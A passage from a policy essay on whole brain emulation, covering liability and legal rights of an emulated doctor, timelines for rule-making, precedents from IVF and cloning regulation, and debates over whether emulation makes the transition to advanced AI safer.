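Suppose the emulation overlooks the signs of a heart attack and a patient dies. According to Liebman, the law currently makes an AI's creator liable for the harm it causes. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California rule, in force since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from claiming as a defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The company could still argue that the patient would have died anyway.

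An Ohio proposal would prevent an AI from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as a company executive, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. It would also make owners and developers responsible.

These rules give the company a strong reason to supervise the emulation, but they leave the patient's family with fewer people to sue. If a human doctor had made the mistake, the family could have sued both the doctor and the employer. The emulation has no money, so the family's claim would be worth little if the company were insolvent.

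Some scholars want to make AI systems directly liable. Liebman notes that this would probably require giving them rights, such as the right to own property from which to pay damages. Direct liability could also protect companies instead of victims. A company might give dangerous work to an emulation with $1,000 in its account, then tell the victims to sue the emulation. Making the company liable and requiring it to carry insurance would protect victims better.

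Copying emulations would create a new problem for criminal law. If a company runs 100 copies of an emulation and one commits fraud, the other 99 have done nothing. But if the emulation had already decided to commit the fraud before the company copied it, all 100 would remember making that decision, even if only one carried it out.

### May the company make it work?

Ruth's emulation would have no clear right to be paid, to rest or to quit. Federal minimum-wage law protects employed individuals, and courts would probably read "individuals" to mean human beings.

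The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution looks more promising because it bans slavery and involuntary servitude without mentioning persons. In 2012 a federal judge rejected a claim that SeaWorld was enslaving five orcas, ruling that the amendment applies only to humans. An emulation that remembered medical school and asked to stop working would have a much stronger case than the orcas did, but it might still lose for the same reason.

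At first, paying the emulation a wage of $150 an hour would add less than 0.4% to its owner's running cost of $40,000 an hour. The right to resign would matter much more, because one resignation could leave the company paying $350 million a year for hardware with no product. If running costs fell to $10 an hour, wages would become the larger expense, and companies would have a strong reason to oppose wages too.

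### Which questions could block deployment?

The emulation's lack of rights would make deployment easier, because the company wouldn't have to ask its permission, share its earnings with it or keep it running when customers left. Leaving questions about inheritance, copying, deletion and wages unanswered could therefore do great harm without delaying deployment.

Other people's rights are more likely to stop the company. If Ruth had donated her brain only for research, her relatives could ask a court to block a commercial service. Her former patients could object that the company was selling access to a mind that knew their medical histories. In Europe, the company might be unable to comply with requests to erase personal data, and a regulator could order it to stop using the emulation.

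Ruth's medical licence also ended when she died. The National Law Review describes a California law that stops AI providers from implying that their products hold a healthcare licence. The company could offer the emulation as an adviser to licensed doctors, or use it for work that doesn't require a licence. Licensing rules would restrict what the first emulations did but wouldn't keep them all out of use.

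If the emulation were legally recognised as a person, its refusal to work could block deployment altogether. Uncertainty about its legal status might also discourage deployment, since investors would have to consider that a court could later free an emulation they had paid for. Laws like Tennessee's reduce that risk for investors but also remove a possible source of protection for the emulation.

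### Could competition protect emulations?

Sandberg proposes giving emulations strict privacy protection, along with ownership or legal protection of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. He also suggests encrypting them or running them on tamper-resistant machines. If Ruth's emulation owned its computer, the company could no longer decide on its own to delete the emulation and reuse the equipment.

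Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that such rules would be enough. He considers someone extremely vulnerable if they need something to flourish and can get it only from one source that is free to withhold it. An emulation depends on its host in this way for its existence. A government that regulated the host would take over some of that power, but the people enforcing the rules could also be selfish or ignorant.

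He finds problems with each of the usual proposals. Companies could capture a licensing body, because the right to create emulations would be valuable. There is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect their subjects. Several studies have found that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Voters could in theory correct a failing regulator, but he doubts they would pay enough attention to emulations to notice the failure.

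Chomanski's alternative is polycentric, meaning that many independent institutions would share the work:

1. Emulations earn money and use some of it to buy protection.
2. Competing agencies offer to protect them, and look for mistreated emulations because these are potential customers.
3. An emulation that is unhappy with its agency moves to another.
4. Emulations can also choose their citizenship, so governments compete to protect them in return for taxes.

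If scanning preserved personal identity, people could sign up with an agency before they died. Ruth would then have someone to enforce her agreement after her executor had gone.

The main objection is that competition could lower protection instead of raising it. Governments would also compete for the companies that own the computers, and those companies might prefer places with few rules. Many shipowners already register their ships in countries with low taxes and weakly enforced labour standards. An emulation can't move unless its host releases the files, and the host could even alter the emulation so that it no longer wanted to leave.

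Copying would also weaken its bargaining position. If the company could replace Ruth's emulation with another copy that asked for less, competition would push pay down towards the cost of running the hardware, leaving nothing to spend on protection. Chomanski's system therefore can't work unless someone enforces central rules that let emulations own money, make contracts and leave, and that stop hosts from tampering with them. Competing agencies could be useful in addition to those rules. His evidence against central institutions is also weaker than it looks, because studies that find no benefit from investigating families don't show that a market would do better.

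Chomanski accepts that his system wouldn't work for animal emulations, because they can't sign contracts. For them, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of any damages. This could give people a financial reason to hope for abuse, so he suggests liability insurers could help limit it. The same remedy could help Ruth's emulation in a state like Tennessee. Legislators could let a charity sue the company for mistreating the emulation, and they wouldn't have to declare it a person.

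## How policy made in advance could delay, speed or steer deployment

Suppose, purely for illustration, that human emulation works in 2060, that nobody may use it commercially until a government has written rules for it, and that writing them takes 15 years. If officials start in 2060, deployment begins in 2075. If they start by 2045, it can begin in 2060. In general,

deployment year = the later of T and S + R

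where T is the year the technology is ready, S the year rule-making starts and R the number of years it takes.

| Rule-making starts | Rules ready | Deployment if the technology is ready in 2060 | Deployment if it is ready in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 2075 | 2075 | 2075 |
| 2050 | 2065 | 2065 | 2065 |
| 2045 | 2060 | 2060 | 2060 |
| 2030 | 2045 | 2060 | 2050 |

Starting in 2030 instead of 2045 gains nothing if emulation arrives in 2060, but it saves ten years if emulation arrives early.

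Early action can also add delay. Suppose a legislature bans emulation in 2040, reconsiders only once the technology works, and takes ten years to repeal the ban. If officials can't start writing rules until the repeal, deployment slips to 2085.

All of this assumes that companies have to wait for the rules. Very little American law would currently make them wait, so a company might start selling an emulation's services in 2060. Emulations would then be deployed without safeguards for those 15 years. Early rule-making is useful either way, but it changes the date of deployment only if companies have to wait.

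### When would officials have to start?

Fifteen years is a long time for one country to make policy. In 2011 the United States proposed revising its rules on research with human subjects, and laboratories had to comply from 2019. Britain passed a law on embryo research eight years after appointing a committee on the subject. Policy on emulation might take longer because emulation affects property, employment and criminal law as well as research. Sandberg thinks adapting to it may take a global effort lasting decades.

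His model gives rough deadlines, assuming emulation arrives at all. It puts the chance of arrival at 25% by 2053 and 50% by 2064. To have a 75% chance of finishing a 15-year process first, officials would have to start by 2038. They could wait until 2049 if they accepted an even chance. If the process takes 30 years, the deadline for a 75% chance was 2023.

The deadlines are much tighter if AI does most of the research. Emulation might then follow superintelligence within one to four years, in which case a 15-year policy process that began with the first superintelligent system would finish more than a decade after emulation arrived. AI could help draft the rules, but legislatures would still have to agree on them.

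### What governments and funders could do

Funding affects research years before deployment. A funder can choose which step to speed up, and can require grantees to share data or to limit pain in emulated animals. Spending on a step that isn't the slowest won't bring emulation forward, though it may change who controls the technology and how many brains people have scanned by the time emulation works. Funders also can't set conditions for companies that don't need their money.

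Ethics approval affects the animal experiments, the first human scan and the testing that follows. Governments could require in advance that ethics committees review any attempt to run a human emulation, even if the donor is dead and the funding is private. Otherwise the first committee to receive an application would have no procedure for it, and the builders would have to wait while the committee wrote one. Approval could also be too lenient, if a committee with no expertise in emulation passed whatever the builders proposed.

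Staged licensing would regulate deployment directly. A regulator might first let a company run one emulation in a laboratory, then serve a few customers, and only later make copies. This resembles drug trials of increasing size, and it would let some use begin before every question was answered.

The details of a licence could greatly affect deployment. If a licence required a year of simulated experience before any commercial use, an emulation running at five times natural speed would finish in about ten weeks, while one running at 1/65 of natural speed would take 65 years. A requirement written in simulated time could therefore ban slow emulations by accident. But a short test could miss faulty learning rules, which might show up only after months.

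Security standards would apply wherever someone stores or runs an emulation. The state of a human model takes up 1 to 3 petabytes, so copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take between nine days and four weeks. A rule limiting outgoing traffic could make the theft easy to notice, but it wouldn't stop an employee from leaving with a few boxes of drives, and no standard can undo a leak. The cost of running a stolen copy would offer some protection at first, but less as hardware got cheaper.

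How long a moratorium delays deployment depends on whether it bans scanning, running or selling emulations. A ban on sales would leave researchers free to finish the technology, so deployment could begin soon after the ban ended. A ban on human scans would stop the work at an earlier stage, so developers would still need years of scanning and testing afterwards. Moratoria also depend on enforcement, which can come too late. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should yet attempt this. A court later sent him to prison.

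A long moratorium could also make the eventual change more abrupt. If the cost of running an emulation falls tenfold every seven years, each dollar will buy about 27 times as many emulations at the end of a ten-year pause as at the start.

International agreement would mainly affect where deployment happens. Without it, companies could move to whichever country had the loosest rules. Inspectors could probably find a factory with thousands of microscopes, but a data centre running emulations might look like any other. Limits on scanning would therefore be easier to enforce than limits on running emulations, but an agreement would do little once someone had a good scan to copy.

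### Two precedents from reproductive medicine

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Britain in 1978. The British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and in 1984 the committee recommended that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point the embryo develops a structure called the primitive streak, after which it can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

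For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely affected research, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew them for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its guidance in 2021, and Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days in 2024.

Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. A Council of Europe protocol banning human cloning opened for signature in January 1998 and took effect in 2001 for the countries that had ratified it.

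| | 14-day limit | Bans on reproductive cloning |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | First IVF baby, 1978 | Dolly, announced in 1997 |
| First major rules | Recommended in 1984, British law in 1990 | Funding ban in 1997, European protocol in 1998 |
| What it allows | Research up to a fixed day | No births, though many countries allow cloned embryos for research |
| When it began to bind | About 2016 | Unclear, since nobody has shown that human cloning would be safe |
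| Main effect | Research continued within a limit | No confirmed birth of a cloned human |

The 14-day limit is the better model for anyone who wants emulation to go ahead under control. Warnock's committee chose a boundary that inspectors could check without anyone having to decide when an embryo becomes a person. In 1985 a bill to ban British embryo research altogether won a large majority in an early vote before it ran out of time, so a clear limit may have saved the research. A similar rule might forbid running a human emulation awake for more than an hour of simulated time without further review. Inspectors could use computer logs to check whether the builders had complied, without first having to prove that the emulation was conscious.

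The effect of the bans on human cloning is hard to judge. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents or doctors would accept that record for a child. Most people already opposed what the bans prohibited. A working emulation could have paying customers and government support, so a ban on emulation would face much more pressure.

Cloning also shows how early definitions can fail. Britain's 1990 law defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the law didn't cover cloned embryos. Parliament could close the gap easily because no business yet depended on it, and it passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning less than three weeks after the ruling. An appeal court later overturned the ruling.

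France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning in 2001, but the talks collapsed. Nearly every country opposed cloning babies, but some insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Negotiators on emulation could face the same problem if some countries wanted to ban only copies of people and others wanted to ban emulated animals as well.

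### The case for getting there sooner

Whether policy should speed up or slow down emulation is disputed. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because processors would be slower then and its effects more gradual. If running costs fall tenfold every seven years, the same budget would run nearly 200 times as many emulations in 2064 as in 2048.

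They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More people would then have been scanned by the time the models started to work, so the first emulations wouldn't all be copies of a few individuals. But early scans might leave out something essential, such as a receptor.

Computer security matters at least as much to Eckersley and Sandberg's argument. If owners can keep control of their processors, the number of emulations depends on what people will pay for, and they consider emulation comparatively safe. If processing time is easy to steal, a group could run many emulations on other people's machines. Eckersley and Sandberg think this would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

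Whether builders should publish their methods also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if the computers running it are secure, and may make it more dangerous if they aren't. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software. By their reasoning, it would be risky to encourage openness now and postpone security standards.

Bringing emulation forward from 2064 to 2048 would make the early population smaller but would also leave 16 fewer years to write rules. Since Sandberg himself thinks adaptation may take decades, the argument for speed is much stronger if governments start preparing now.

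### Bostrom's warning

Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without copying any brain closely enough to count as an emulation. Such a system could be powerful without having human values.

Even if a push for emulation succeeded, AI could eventually become more powerful than emulations, and the world would face a second dangerous transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, says this transition might be milder than one straight to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it. According to the summary, Bostrom thinks that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the balance is unclear once the second is included.

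The balance could be close, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while if emulation comes first, the transition to emulation carries a 5% risk and the later transition to AI carries 12%. The combined risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.88, or 16.4%, so emulation looks better. Now suppose the push for emulation has only a 50% chance of success, and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI with a 25% risk. The average risk rises to 20.7%, so the push does slightly more harm than good.

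Bostrom also doubts the usual reasons for thinking emulations are safer than AI. People understand human behaviour fairly well, but they would know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. An emulation might do useful work before it was accurate enough to share the original person's values, and human values are often not very good anyway. It is also not obvious that emulation would bring slower change than AI.

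He thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that people can learn to control advanced AI unaided and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The second condition now looks doubtful, since AGI is more likely to come first, perhaps by a decade or more.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* takes Bostrom's first warning further. Its author thinks a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. The essay considers three ways around this and finds fault with each:

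- A large secret project could keep its partial results to itself, but such a project would probably leak.
- Builders could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but in practice they would have to build and test models of its parts.
- They could leave out the rules by which neurons learn, but the result would be accurate for perhaps a minute and not much more useful than a language model.

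The essay also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data. Training might make the model more capable without making it more human, which would weaken the main reason for expecting it to be safe. This is a problem for the 2025 survey's strategy, which relies on software to infer what researchers can't record.

Funders face a difficulty because the knowledge still missing for emulation may also be the dangerous knowledge. Wiring diagrams probably reveal less about how the brain learns, and the author is a little more sympathetic to work on them. But nobody can finish a human emulation without the learning rules, so funding only the safer research may not change when emulation arrives.

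Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily reveal advances useful to AI. Builders may be able to copy neural algorithms without understanding them, which was the hope behind the 2008 roadmap. That hope is less convincing if they have to discover how synapses change before a copy can learn.

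The harmful-by-default essay concedes that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to how little of the brain anyone can yet emulate. It points to Flourish, a company it says has $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". If such a company succeeded first, an emulation project would have fewer dangerous findings left to reveal, and the author would find a race to complete an emulation easier to justify.

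### Emulation as a safer route than AI

Other people want to hasten emulation because they fear AI. They argue that an emulation of a trustworthy person would start with human values, whereas nobody knows how to give such values reliably to an AI built from scratch, and that copies of that person could then work on making AI safe. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, presents emulation as a possible aid to building safe AI, but not as a stable end point. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about one proposal to speed up the technology, with Sandberg among the participants.

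*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* responds to three versions of this idea. The first is to copy trusted people and run the copies quickly during a crisis. The essay argues that emulations would probably arrive after AGI and cost far more than hiring the person. Small errors in the chemistry could also leave the copy "effectively drunk or insane", and even an accurate copy might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

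The second version is to make an emulation gradually more intelligent until it surpasses any AI. Since minor changes in brain chemistry alter personality, the much larger changes needed here could alter values too. Developers would also have to stop improving AI while the emulation caught up.

The third is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. The essay objects that language models already contain a lot of information about those values, and that researchers can interview living people without killing anyone.

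These replies are strong if AI development continues at full speed but weaker if governments stop it, because emulations would then face no better competitor. The essay accepts this and treats a worldwide moratorium on further AI development as the best case for investing in emulation.

### The value of arriving before a moratorium collapses

The essay estimates how much it would help to have emulations slightly earlier in that case. It assumes that the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that building emulations takes T = 12 months, and that $100 million of earlier spending would save Δ = 0.3 months, or about nine days.

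The saving matters only if the moratorium collapses during those nine days. Had it collapsed earlier, the emulations would have been too late anyway. Had it lasted longer, they would have been in time without the extra spending. On the essay's description, the count of months runs up to T without the collapse, and the collapse then comes within the next Δ. The chance of surviving for T months is e^(−hT), so the chance that the spending makes the difference is

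V = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ)) ≈ hΔ e^(−hT)

The approximation works because hΔ is small. To find the most favourable h, set the derivative of the last expression to zero:

dV/dh = Δ e^(−hT) × (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

The spending therefore helps most when the moratorium lasts 12 months on average, the same as the time needed to build emulations. Substituting h = 1/T gives

V* = Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

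Other values of h give less:

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that saving 0.3 months matters |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.03% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

Because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the essay uses 0.3%. It then allows a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would permit a moratorium. Finally, it assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The total benefit of $100 million is

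0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three chances in a million of averting a catastrophe. The essay considers this poor value, though it thinks the first $10 million might be worthwhile because it would save half as much time for a tenth of the money.

The algebra is sound, but the answer depends heavily on Δ. If early measurements of how synapses change saved three months instead of nine days, the best-case chance would rise from 0.9% to about 8%. Nobody knows whether they could save that much time.

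The 12-month timeline is just as uncertain, because the essay assumes that very capable AI does most of the research. A moratorium would have to stop developers from building better AI while letting emulation builders use existing AI. If it also banned that use, emulation might take 20 years instead of one, and the best-case value of saving nine days would fall to about 0.05%.

The formula also treats the moratorium's collapse as random, but governments could make the moratorium last longer through inspections and penalties. Under the essay's assumptions, a moratorium that lasts 12 months on average has a 37% chance of still being in force when emulations are ready. Doubling that average to 24 months raises the chance to 61%. Strengthening the moratorium would therefore help far more than saving nine days of research.

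### Acting too early or too late

In 1980, the British academic David Collingridge described a general dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can still change how it develops but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it is expensive.

Rules made too early for emulation could easily cover the wrong thing. A law written today might regulate scans of individual people, but the first emulation might be generic, assembled from thousands of donors. The American statutes that deny personhood to AI may already have this problem.

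Rules made after emulations are already in use would have to take something away from those who benefit from them. A company that had spent tens of billions of dollars on emulations would fight any rule that let the emulations resign. Customers might depend on them too, and a government that used emulations for military planning would be reluctant to sign a treaty against it.

Legislators could reduce the problem by separating what they can decide now from what they can't. A law could settle decades ahead whether a brain donor must consent to copying, because the answer doesn't depend on how synapses work. The law could also empower a regulator to decide later which patterns of activity indicate pain in a faulty emulation, since that is a scientific question. An early ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, so that it wouldn't stay in force by default.

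Another approach is to tie each stage of rule-making to a scientific milestone. A validated fly emulation might trigger work on standards for emulated animals, and a validated mouse emulation might trigger work on human licences. This would suit slow progress. If the mouse emulation worked in 2045 and the human one in 2060, officials would have exactly the 15 years they need. On Schons's optimistic schedule, the gap is about 13 years, so they would finish about two years late. If AI cut the gap to a few months, the mouse emulation would come too late to serve as a signal, and the main rules would already have to be in place.

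### How little preparation there has been

Very few people are working on any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethical and social questions out of their 2025 survey, along with consciousness and the preservation of personality. That is reasonable for a technical document, but it means the field's most detailed plan for building an emulation doesn't cover who may run one. The 2026 essay on the AI transition also sets aside the risks that emulation might bring later.

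The older work is mostly about principles. In a 2014 paper on ethics, Sandberg asked how moral concerns should shape responsible policy for the field, and Eckersley and Sandberg looked for policies that might make emulation safer. In *Whole brain emulation* (2022), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilton favours research on governing emulation and is cautious about speeding up the technology. None of this amounts to a draft licence, security standard or treaty, and no government appears to have published one.

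Preparing policy in advance would be cheap compared with the technology. Ten specialists at $200,000 a year would cost $30 million over 15 years, less than the cost of running a single emulation for five weeks at $40,000 an hour.
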